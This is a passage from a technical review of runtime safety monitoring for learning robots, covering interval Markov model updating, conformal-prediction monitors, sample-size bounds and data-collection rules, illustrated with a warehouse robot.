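The new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency. The method keeps two values of n. It uses the larger one if the new data agree with the prior intervals and the smaller one if they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence. For upper bounds, a conflict means at least one outcome of the action was more frequent than its upper bound allows, and for lower bounds, at least one was less frequent than its lower bound allows.

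Suppose the interval for a collision is 0.001 to 0.004, with a prior strength of 500 to 1,000, and the robot has four collisions in its next 200 crossings. The observed frequency of 0.02 is above 0.004, so the method uses n = 500. The new upper bound is

(500 × 0.004 + 4) / (500 + 200) = 6/700 ≈ 0.0086

With n = 500, the lower bound on the probability that a crossing is not clean also rises, because the share of clean crossings, 0.98, is below the old lower bound of 0.996 for clean crossings. The new bound is 4.5/700, or about 0.0064, so the new interval lies entirely above the old one. The worst-case probability of ten clean crossings falls from 0.961 to 0.918, and the margin falls from +0.011 to −0.032. The table shows how much these values depend on the prior strength.

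| Prior strength used | New upper bound | Worst case over ten crossings | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0086 | 0.918 | −0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.935 | −0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.958 | +0.008 |

With a prior strength of 10,000, the margin would stay positive. But if the true collision probability were 0.004, the robot would have four or more collisions in 200 crossings less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed.

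A high prior strength can come from a long record as well as from an engineer's overconfidence. Every update adds the number of new observations to the strength, so the robot reacts more slowly to change as its record grows. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength for environments that may change. Suppose the upper bound is 0.004 when the second shift doubles the collision probability to 0.008, and collisions occur at exactly that rate. With a strength of 500, the margin turns negative after about 190 crossings, which include one or two collisions. With a strength of 10,000, it takes about 3,900 crossings and 31 collisions.

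The cap also makes the margin more sensitive to chance. With a strength of 500, two collisions in 200 crossings are enough to make the margin negative. A robot that still meets the requirement, with a collision probability of 0.004, would have at least two collisions in about 19% of batches of this size. The test for conflict does not help, because it treats every possible batch of 200 crossings as a conflict. The observed frequency in such a batch is always a multiple of 0.005, so it can never fall between 0.001 and 0.004.

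The width of the interval is a more serious concern. Suilen and colleagues designed the method so that an interval can widen after a conflict, which can happen when an action has three or more outcomes because the two bounds may then use different strengths. With only "collision" and "no collision", both bounds always use the same strength, and the interval shrinks at every update. In the example, its width falls from 0.003 to 0.0021, even though the observed frequency of 0.02 is far outside both the old and new intervals. With the strength capped at its starting values, ten batches of 200 crossings would shrink the width to about 0.0001. The worst case would then be almost the same as a point estimate based mainly on recent batches, and the margin would no longer account for uncertainty about the collision probability.

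Brorholt and colleagues note that linearly updating intervals do not retain a PAC guarantee, and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) states that the learned interval MDP may fail to include the true MDP. The same paper reports that the intervals have nevertheless been tighter in experiments while remaining sound. If the environment stays fixed and the strength has no cap, the intervals converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate.

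### How the two rules performed

Suilen and colleagues tested both rules on six simulated benchmarks, two of which were versions of the same betting game.

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| Chain | Reach the last of 30 states in as few steps as possible, where a failed step sends the agent back to the start |
| Aircraft | Pass another aircraft without a collision |
| Grid | Cross a slippery 10 × 10 grid without falling into a trap |
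| Bandit | Find the action with the highest success probability among 99 |
| Betting game, two versions | Finish six bets with as many coins as possible, with a win probability of 0.8 or 0.2 |

They compared the two rules with point estimates and with a modified version of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also keeps confidence bounds. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The linearly updating intervals started at 0.0001 to 0.9999, which encodes almost no information, with a prior strength of 5 to 10. The Hoeffding intervals used an error rate of 0.01.

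In all six benchmarks, the linearly updating method was the first to find an optimal policy, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. The method also predicted its own performance most accurately. The three methods that use intervals generally, though not always, underestimated how well their policies would do, which is the safe direction. If the experiments used the printed formula, the Hoeffding intervals were too narrow for their guarantee to hold, so the comparison does not show how correct intervals would have performed.

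Bad early estimates led every method to a worse policy in at least one environment. On the chain, both interval rules switched to a worse policy after about five trajectories, probably because of a few unlucky observations, and recovered by about the hundredth. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and needed more than 100,000 to recover. In the betting game with poor odds, only the point estimates led to a worse policy, and correcting it took almost 10,000 trajectories.

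To test adaptation, Suilen and colleagues let the agent learn the chain and then swapped the transition probabilities, which reversed the best action. They made the swap after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories and tried three caps on the prior strength, with a partly random exploration policy. Of the three methods compared, only the linearly updating method found optimal policies both before and after the swap, while point estimates and UCRL2 did not. It adapted faster with lower caps. They left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee those intervals provide has no meaning once the probabilities change.

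The swap experiment is good evidence that a capped memory helps an agent relearn after a sudden, drastic change. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because it measured how well the policies performed. A monitor for the robot would also need the worst-case value to stay below the true probability of success while the model adjusts to the change, and recovering the best policy does not show that it would.

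Brorholt and colleagues compared the same estimators in a more demanding setting, where the agent learns its policy and its model at the same time. They used the estimates to build a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky according to the model, and again ran each configuration 100 times, on five simulated tasks. On all but the aircraft task, most estimators needed only one or two updates, made every 1,000 episodes, before the shield usually found actions that met its safety threshold. In some cases, Hoeffding intervals never became precise enough for this.

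Assuming the worst case did not always produce the safest policy. In the aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route and collected data on it, so the intervals there became narrow. Less familiar routes kept wide intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route even though a safer one might have existed. The robot could get stuck in the main corridor in the same way. A low margin can reflect either real danger or a lack of data, and the lower bound alone doesn't show which.

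Brorholt and colleagues assume the environment doesn't change, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. The 2022 experiments are therefore still the most direct test of the margin's inputs in a changing world.

Suilen et al. and Brorholt et al. also assume that the agent knows the transition graph. Updating can correct the probabilities of outcomes already in the model, but it cannot add new outcomes. If the robot's model of the shortcut has no transition for meeting a forklift, its intervals don't account for that possibility, and the margin can be positive however dangerous the forklifts are.

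## Can a monitor warn of a violation before it happens?

After two readings of the robot's trip to the dock, its final safety margin could still be anywhere from −0.5 m to 0.9 m. Predictive monitoring can narrow this range by forecasting the remaining readings, bounding the forecast error, and calculating the lowest robustness within that bound.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, explain why even a verified system needs such a monitor. If engineers certify a system as safe with probability 0.99, one run in a hundred may still be unsafe, and the certificate doesn't show whether the current run is unsafe. The forecast can come from any trajectory predictor. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences.

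### Bounding the forecast error

Suppose that, after two readings, the predictor expects the nearest worker to be 1.1 m away at the third and 1.2 m away at the fourth. The predicted safety margin is then 0.6 m. Conformal prediction uses past errors to determine how far to trust this margin.

In the "split" version, engineers divide the recorded trips into a training set for the predictor and a separate calibration set. They keep the two apart because a predictor usually does better on its own training trips, which would make its errors look too small. For each calibration trip, they hide everything after the second reading, run the predictor, and record a score, the predicted margin minus the actual one. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. Here are nine invented scores in metres, in order:

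−0.30, −0.15, −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.65

Now the robot makes a tenth trip. If all ten trips come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth calibration score is therefore 8/10. In general, the p-th smallest of k scores covers the new one with probability at least p/(k + 1), so a failure probability of δ requires

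p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For δ = 0.2, p is 8 and the error bound C is 0.35 m. With probability at least 0.8, the forecast is too optimistic by no more than that, which puts the lower bound on this trip's margin at 0.25 m. The monitor can clear the trip. At 90%, the bound is 0.65 m and the margin could be −0.05 m, so the monitor cannot clear it. At 95%, p would be 10, but there is no tenth score and the bound is infinite. That level needs at least 19 calibration trips.

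The argument holds for any predictor and any shape of distribution. A poor predictor makes large errors, which widen the bound but do not invalidate it.

The 80% is an average over all trips and all calibration sets. If nine trips in ten go through empty corridors, the bound could hold on 85% of those trips and only 35% of trips through busy corridors, and the average would still be 80%. The 80% also does not apply separately to the trips that the monitor clears. If it clears 40 trips out of 100, the guarantee allows up to 20 violations among those 40. Coverage also varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for sets of nine calibration trips and about 0.3 points for sets of several thousand with a 95% target.

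### Calibrating the margin or the readings

Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method because it calibrates the robustness itself. Their indirect method builds a region around each predicted state, so that the rest of the trajectory stays inside the regions with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor then calculates robustness by the usual rules, using each predicate's lowest value in each region.

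The robot has two readings left, so each region gets half of the error rate δ = 0.2, or 0.1. This raises p from 8 to 9, which selects the largest error in the calibration set. Suppose the largest errors in the predicted distance are 0.5 m for the third reading and 0.8 m for the fourth.

| Reading | Predicted distance (m) | Region (m) | Lowest margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.1 |
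| Fourth | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | −0.1 |

The worst case is −0.1 m, so the indirect method does not clear a trip that the direct method cleared with 0.25 m to spare. But it shows that the trouble is at the fourth reading, which a planner could use to slow the robot down in time. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, calls the direct method "accurate" and the indirect one "interpretable". Its example is an aircraft that must keep a safe altitude and fly slowly near the ground. A single low number would not show which requirement was at risk.

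Both methods can keep the same predictor when the specification changes, because the predictor forecasts states rather than verdicts. However, the direct method needs new calibration scores.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The monitor had to check, at the 95% level, that the altitude would stay at or above 750 m for the next 200 time steps (two seconds). Dividing the 5% error allowance among 200 regions leaves 0.00025 for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. The team had 5,680, so each region had to be as large as the largest calibration error. In 100 test flights, neither method cleared a flight that went on to violate the requirement, but the indirect estimates of robustness were more conservative.

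The second test used two neural-network controllers that steered a simulated car through a long left turn. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a control barrier function, a safety condition learned from expert driving. The car had to stay near the centre of the lane. If it strayed far from it, it had to return within five seconds and then stay close for another five. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs per controller, so they could test only the direct method.

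| Direct method, 95% target | Bound held (of 100 runs) | Cleared, then violated |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The results fit the theory, including the 92, since a monitor with exactly 95% coverage would score 92 or lower about one time in eight. The last column is weaker evidence, because a monitor that never cleared anything would score zero in every row.

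### Allowing for a limited shift

The ranking argument fails if the new trip comes from a different distribution than the calibration trips. The warehouse's second shift would cause this, and so would moving from a simulator to a real robot. A learning agent can also cause it by adopting a new policy, even if nothing outside the agent changes.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, widen the bound to allow for a shift of limited size. They can measure its size in several ways, of which total variation distance is the simplest. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability 1 − δ + ε under the old conditions still has probability at least 1 − δ under the new ones. The monitor therefore aims for a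 higher level on the old data:

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

For the robot's nine trips, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, p rises to 9. The lower bound on the margin drops to −0.05 m, so the monitor no longer clears the trip. With ε = 0.2, the error bound is infinite. The shift ε must therefore be smaller than the failure probability δ, and the method needs more data as the shift approaches that limit. At the 95% level, 19 calibration trips are enough without a shift, but a shift of 0.04 requires 99.

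The engineer must know ε in advance and cannot estimate it from the old data alone. Zhao and colleagues could estimate it by comparing samples from the old and new distributions because they had simulated both. The warehouse would have no sample from the new distribution on the first night of the second shift. They suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, so the guarantee depends on how well the engineer chooses it.

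In a simplified F-16 example with slightly noisier flights and an estimated shift of 0.142, only the widened version of the direct method reached its 80% target. The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector at moderate speed before putting it down. Moving the range of starting positions by one centimetre along each of two axes produced an estimated shift of 0.051. That shift was well within the limit for the 80% target, but it would have been too large for the method to work with a 95% target.

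Zhao and colleagues also made the indirect method less conservative. They divide the error at each time step by the largest error found at that step in separate data, and keep only the highest ratio for each trip. A single calibrated bound then covers all the steps, so the monitor no longer has to divide δ among them. With the old division, the shift had to be smaller than δ divided by the number of steps.

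### Adjusting the bound as errors appear

Unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever it detects them can give false alarms. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a simulated balancing task. The trajectories were often very unlike the training data, yet the controller frequently kept the pole upright. They therefore monitor the specification itself and use adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, to correct the bound as errors come in. This method does not require a limit on the distribution shift.

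The monitor replaces the fixed failure probability δ with a value δₜ that it updates at every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the forecast was too optimistic by more than the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. With the values Lin and colleagues use, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so δₜ can stay level only if about 10% of the steps are misses.

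At each time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It forecasts the next five states from the last five and calculates their robustness.
2. It compares the forecast from five steps ago with what actually happened and adds the error to the calibration scores.
3. It recalculates the bound using δₜ, records whether this error exceeded it, and updates δₜ.
4. It raises an alarm if the predicted robustness is below the bound.

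The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps,

(average of eₜ) − δ = (δ₁ − δ_{T+1}) / (γT)

δₜ cannot go far below 0, where the bound is infinite and a miss is impossible, or far above 1, where every step counts as a miss. The numerator therefore stays small while the denominator grows, and the miss rate approaches δ whatever the data look like. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the miss rate is at most 0.1 + 21/T. That limit is 20.5% over 200 steps, the length of the longest runs in their first test, and 11% over 2,100 steps.

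But this only limits the number of misses, which can still come at the worst moments. Suppose the robot meets a forklift for 20 steps out of every 200, and the bound fails on exactly those 20. The miss rate is 10%, as intended, but the monitor fails during every encounter. Starting from δₜ = 0.1, the monitor can miss 23 times in a row before the bound becomes infinite. A monitor could even meet the target without forecasting anything, by using an infinite bound on 90% of steps and never raising an alarm on the rest.

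The guarantee also doesn't fully match the algorithm as printed. The algorithm compares the current bound with the error of a forecast made five steps earlier, but the alarm depends on how well that bound covers the current forecast's error. The sum above controls only the first of these, and the difference matters most just after a sudden change. Lin and colleagues' theorem about satisfying the specification is even narrower, because it applies only to periods when the monitor raises no alarm.

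### Retraining the predictor

When forecasts get worse, adaptive conformal prediction widens its bounds, which causes more false alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore combine it with incremental learning. The monitor saves the states around every large forecast error. A clustering algorithm later groups these trajectories, and the engineers fine-tune a new predictor on each group. The monitor keeps the old predictors and uses whichever predictor, old or new, best suits the latest states. This prevents a problem that Lin and colleagues saw with a single fine-tuned predictor, which improved at corners but got worse on straight sections.

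The tests of the monitor used two simulated cars, both driven by controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The first was a small F1Tenth car that had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls of a square hallway, using 21 laser distance readings. The tests disturbed it by removing up to five readings or adding noise. The second was a race car whose controller had trained with one other car on the track and was then tested with up to five.

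The table gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor warned about) followed by precision (the share of alarms that were correct), both averaged over ten trials in the most severe conditions.

| Method | Five readings missing | Strongest noise | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a bound | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Standard conformal prediction | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
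| Adaptive | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With five readings missing, adaptive conformal prediction detected no more violations than the standard version, and all of the improvement came from retraining. The average warning time also rose, from 3.1 steps to 4.75 out of a possible five. Under noise and in traffic, the adaptive bound raised recall but also caused many false alarms. Retraining recovered some of the lost precision, but about four in ten alarms on the crowded track were still false.

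The exception was missing readings, where retraining lowered precision. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the errors usually being too small to trigger data collection, which left the new predictor with less data to learn from.

Standard conformal prediction lost its coverage under these shifts. With five other cars, its bound held only 64% of the time, against a target of 90%. The adaptive method stayed within its theoretical limits in a check made without incremental learning. The robust method of Zhao and colleagues did not apply, because the estimated shift was larger than the failure probability in every setting, even on data meant to match the training conditions. Its reported coverage on the undisturbed F1Tenth car was 41%, compared with 92% for the standard method. This is puzzling, because a wider bound calculated from the same scores should hold at least as often, so the comparison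 between these two methods deserves little weight.

For a learning agent, the main limitation of these tests is that the controllers had already finished training, and only the predictor was still learning. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work for controllers that learn as they run, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Estimating risk from partial observations

The monitor for the two cars also had perfect information about their positions and every obstacle, but a warehouse robot cannot see around a blind corner. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) address this with hidden Markov models in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. The system in such a model moves between states that the monitor cannot see directly, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. An interval hidden Markov model gives a range for each transition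 probability, as an interval MDP does. The monitor uses the observations so far to estimate the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, and reports the highest value that the ranges allow.

As an invented example, suppose the probability that a worker is standing behind the corner is between 0.1 and 0.3. The robot's camera detects a shadow, which it does 80% of the time when somebody is there and 10% of the time when nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a worker is there is now between 0.47 and 0.77. If a worker's presence means a 5% risk of collision, the overall risk is between 2.4% and 3.9%, and the monitor reports 3.9%.

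Skurka and colleagues compare their monitors with an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities and makes the best possible estimate from the same observations. If the true model lies within the learned intervals, the learned monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. However, they learn the intervals with the linearly updating method of Suilen and colleagues, which does not guarantee that the intervals contain the true model.

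As with interval MDPs, the intervals converge to the true probabilities if these stay fixed and data keep accumulating. Skurka and colleagues show that the monitor's estimates then approach the ideal ones. Their result requires the learned model to have the same states as the true one, and it requires training runs that record the hidden states, which a simulator can provide. Unlike conformal prediction, it does not show how good the monitor is after a given number of runs.

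The benchmarks included a plane landing near ground vehicles, two robots avoiding each other, and a game of snakes and ladders. Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two model-free ones, which learn to predict risk directly from data. One used regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction. On nearly all the benchmarks small enough to learn well, the interval monitors missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with only modestly more false alarms. Both model-free monitors were much less accurate, but the conformal one was at a disadvantage because it was designed for systems without random dynamics. The comparison did not include Lin and colleagues' monitor.

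On one of the robot benchmarks, an ordinary hidden Markov model with point estimates understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval version almost always overstated it. In a benchmark with dangerous regions that the system rarely visits, like the warehouse shortcut, the ordinary model sometimes gave low risk estimates for high-risk situations.

When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the state variables from the learner, the convergence result no longer applied, and the interval monitor understated some risks on snakes and ladders. Model size was a bigger obstacle. Each risk estimate took about 20 milliseconds on a model with 2,161 states, but no method came close to the ideal monitor on an airport model with 10,760 states. The run on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within the 12-hour limit.

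## When should a small margin trigger more data collection?

More data can raise a low probability margin if the model is based on too little data about the policy, but not if the policy is actually dangerous. The lowest satisfaction probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the highest one helps.

### A three-way rule

Fixing the robot's policy turns its interval MDP into an interval Markov chain, which still has ranges of probabilities but no choices. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) describes verification of such a chain as computing two bounds on the probability of satisfying the formula. The lower bound is the worst case from robust value iteration, and the upper bound comes from the same procedure with the most favourable probabilities. For ten crossings with a required probability of 0.95, there are three possible results:

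| Collision probability per crossing | Lowest satisfaction probability | Highest satisfaction probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.961 | 0.990 | Continue |
| 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.942 | 0.980 | Collect data |
| 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.914 | 0.932 | Change the policy |

In the last row, the policy fails even if every uncertain probability takes its best value. If the interval is correct, further crossings can only confirm the failure. The solver can then search for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability under the most favourable model. If that policy also falls short of 0.95, no route on this map can reach the threshold, so the building or the requirement has to change.

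Delgrange proposes a single threshold, which does not distinguish a robot that needs data from one that needs another policy. Suilen and colleagues built the closest working version of the loop, which compares the worst case with a threshold and samples more trajectories if the result is unsatisfactory. It does not test whether the requirement can be met, so if it can't, the loop would keep sampling until somebody stopped it.

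The rule may also never reach a decision if the true satisfaction probability is almost exactly 0.95, because the two bounds may stay on either side of it however much data the robot collects. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) therefore takes as inputs an indifference region, within which either answer is acceptable, and separate limits on the two kinds of error. For a safety requirement, the region should lie above the threshold, so that the only extra errors it permits are rejections of robots that meet the requirement. With a region from 0.95 to 0.97 and a 1% limit on each error, the robot would need roughly 20,000 crossings.

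### How many crossings does it take?

Ten crossings with a success probability of 0.95 allow a collision probability of about 0.0051 per crossing. Suppose the robot makes N crossings without a collision. If its true collision probability were 0.0051 or more, the chance of such a record would be at most (1 − 0.0051)ᴺ. For 99% confidence, this must be no more than 0.01:

N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0051) ≈ 900

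*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) derives the one-sided Hoeffding bound for a transition probability. At an error rate of γ, the allowance for error is √(ln(1/γ) / 2N). After a clean record, this allowance is the whole upper bound on the collision probability, so

N ≥ ln(100) / (2 × 0.0051²) ≈ 88,000

Both figures are a little lower than those for two-sided intervals, because the whole error rate now goes to the upper bound.

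The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality, as in the two-sided case, does not account for how rare collisions are. After 900 crossings, it bounds the chance of a clean record at 95%, while the exact calculation gives 1%. The number of crossings needed grows with 1/p under the exact calculation and with 1/p² under Hoeffding's inequality, where p is the permitted collision probability. Tightening the requirement to 0.9995 would raise the exact count to about 9,200 crossings and the Hoeffding count to about 9.2 million.

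Even 900 crossings is optimistic, because a robot that meets the requirement can easily fail the trial. With a collision probability of 0.004, it has less than a 3% chance of 900 clean crossings. If it collided in exactly 0.4% of crossings, it would need about 22,000 of them to show that it meets the requirement. A slower robot with a collision probability of 0.001 would pass the 900-crossing trial about 41% of the time. When the margin is small, certifying a better policy may therefore take less data than certifying the current one.

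A clean record also cannot rule out events too rare to have shown up. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies whether samples alone can certify that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. The paper shows that the answer can depend on seeing a single transition of probability ε. This takes at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) samples for a failure probability of δ, the same formula as for the clean record. If a gate on the robot's route opens only once in 1,000 attempts, the robot needs about 4,600 attempts to have a 99% chance of seeing it open.

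Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is always enough. Akshay and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming a known minimum for all nonzero transition probabilities. The requirement "eventually reaches the dock with probability 1" has this problem, but the ten-crossing requirement avoids it because it tolerates events that are rare enough and the robot can count complete crossings.

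### When to check again

A loop that collects data until the margin turns positive reuses its confidence interval at every check. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They prove that, for the usual intervals at small enough error rates, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval at least once if the checks continue forever.

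One remedy is to divide the error rate among the checks, for example by giving check number i the share 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to one. Later checks then get smaller shares, so they need more data to reach the same margin of error. Suilen and colleagues recompute the model and the policies whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled since the last update. A robot with 1,000 logged crossings of a corridor would recompute at 2,000, 4,000 and so on, reaching a million crossings after about ten updates. They use this schedule for efficiency and do not divide the error rate, but the two work well together.

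Kueffner and colleagues instead recommend confidence sequences, which remain valid at every step. One of theirs tests each candidate collision probability q by comparing how well q and a continually updated prediction explain the data. It rejects q once the prediction has done 1/γ times better. If q is the true value, the chance that this ever happens is at most γ. After N clean crossings, the ratio is

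1 / [(N + 1)(1 − q)ᴺ]

and for q = 0.0051 it passes 100 after about 2,420 crossings.

| When the verifier checks, at 99% confidence overall | Clean crossings needed |
|---|---|
| Once, after a number fixed in advance | about 900 |
| After 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 crossings, and so on | 2,000 |
| After every crossing, with a divided error rate | about 4,250 |
| After every crossing, with the confidence sequence | about 2,420 |

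On standard benchmarks, Kueffner and colleagues' best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their corrected version of the earlier approach needed 50 times as many. A conventional procedure with exact binomial intervals and better-spaced checks needed 5.9 times as many, so much of the improvement does not depend on confidence sequences. These tests measured how many samples were needed to estimate the best achievable probability to a given precision, which is harder than determining whether one policy clears a threshold.

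The doubling schedule may update the model too slowly if the warehouse changes. After 100,000 crossings, the next update could be another 100,000 crossings away, and the second shift might begin the next morning. A monitor needs to check recent data more often, even if the main model keeps to the schedule.

### Which data to collect

More data helps only if it covers transitions that affect whether the specification is met. Suilen and colleagues sample along paths towards the target and restart once reaching it is either certain or impossible. For the robot, a run would end at the tenth crossing or the first collision, and would exclude data from the charging bay.

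These methods choose actions with an optimistic policy, the one that would be best if every uncertain probability took its most favourable value. The shortcut's probability intervals are wide, so under this assumption it looks nearly free of collisions, and the robot tries it. If the shortcut is dangerous, the data soon make it look less attractive. When the environment may change, the methods also add some random actions, because a purely optimistic agent may never return to a route it has rejected.

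Optimism is a good way to find a better policy, but it can waste crossings when the question is whether the current policy passes. If that policy keeps the robot in the main corridor, data about the shortcut don't help answer the question. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, address it by calculating how much the verified bound would change with one more sample of each uncertain probability, then sampling where the change is largest.

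The example is a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain, with an unknown probability of slipping on each. The expected journey is 25.51 steps under the estimated slip probabilities and 21.62 under the true ones. The table shows three of the terrains.

| Terrain | Samples so far | Estimated slipping probability | True probability | Effect of a change in the estimate | Effect of one more sample on the upper bound |
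|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 | −0.07 |

The journey time is most sensitive to terrain 4, but the vehicle already has many samples there, so another would change little. Terrain 3 has a poor estimate, but the route never crosses it. The method picks terrain 1, where the estimate is in fact furthest from the true value. Badings and colleagues computed derivatives that measure this kind of sensitivity for models with over a million states, and report that the derivatives guided sampling effectively on an unknown Markov chain with hundreds of parameters.

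### Collecting data without collisions

Running the 900-crossing trial on a robot with a low margin would be reckless. If the robot's collision probability were 0.0051 per crossing, it would hit somebody at least once in 99% of such trials, and four or five times on average. The methods above do not prevent these collisions. Suilen and colleagues assume free access to the environment for sampling, and Kueffner and colleagues note that their method explicitly explores unsafe states.

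A simulator lets engineers test any situation as often as they like, including a worker stepping out at the worst moment. But the resulting probabilities describe the simulator, and a million simulated crossings cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often workers step out. Logged data come from the real warehouse and add no risk, but they cover only what the robot did before. A log from the main corridor contains almost nothing about the shortcut, and the verifier cannot get more data from it.

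Supervised trials, with a person ready to stop the robot, can fill that gap. Engineers can't tell whether the robot would have collided if the person hadn't intervened, so they have to count each intervention as a collision to avoid underestimating the collision rate. Supervision can also change the behaviour being measured, for example if workers keep clear of a supervised robot.

A world model makes it possible to combine these sources by splitting a dangerous event into parts. Suppose a collision requires a worker to step into the robot's path and the robot then to fail to stop. A camera watches 600 periods, each as long as a crossing, and records a worker stepping out in 12 of them. At 99.5% confidence, the probability of a worker stepping out in such a period is below 0.04. To keep the collision probability below 0.0051, the robot's probability of then failing to stop must be below 0.0051/0.04,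 or about 0.128. Testing the robot with a dummy can show this, again at 99.5% confidence, after 39 successful stops.

Together, the two parts support the requirement at 99% confidence without putting a worker at risk, but only if the dummy moves like a worker and workers behave the same whether or not the robot is there. They also cover only this kind of collision, while 900 real crossings would cover every kind.

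### Setting the threshold

The three-way rule starts data collection when the margin reaches zero, which may be too late if the robot is already operating. A threshold above zero gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. An example is the earlier case of linearly updating intervals with a prior strength of 500, where the upper bound on the collision probability is 0.004 and the true probability doubles to 0.008.

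| Alarm when the margin falls below | Crossings until the alarm, if collisions occur at exactly the new rate | False alarms per batch of 90, if the true probability is still 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 194 | 5% |
| 0.005 | about 87 | 30% |

The better threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a camera recording, a false alarm does little harm, and the higher threshold makes sense. If it sends the robot on extra crossings, false alarms put workers at risk, and the robot would explore where its margin is lowest. A low margin should therefore first trigger data collection that needs no contact between robots and people.

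### Monitoring the learning process

The agent's learning progress could also trigger more data collection. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes three monitors for this progress and illustrates them with a fictional police department that learns where to send a patrol car each hour.

**Quality of learning** measures how uncertain the agent's value estimates are. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting less. The monitor reconstructs the transition probabilities and rewards from the agent's experience, then estimates the bias and standard deviation that limited data causes in each value. In the example, the agent has learned enough when, in every state, the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%. Until the agent has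 tried every action in every state, the monitor returns "unverified".

**Distance to the optimal policy** compares the current policy's value with an estimate of the best possible value. The monitor uses one set of data to find the best policy and another to evaluate it, because a planner tends to pick policies whose value it overestimates. The monitor reports a range for the ratio of the two values. The example requires at least 50% at the lower end and 70% at the upper end.

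**Time to learn** is the predicted number of steps the agent needs to evaluate a new policy. With learning rate α and discount factor γ (here the weight on later rewards), each full update multiplies the remaining change in the values by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.625 in the example. The monitor calculates how many updates bring the change below a tolerance, then multiplies that number by the longest average wait between visits to a relevant state and action. The monitor predicted 62 steps, and the agent needed about 30.

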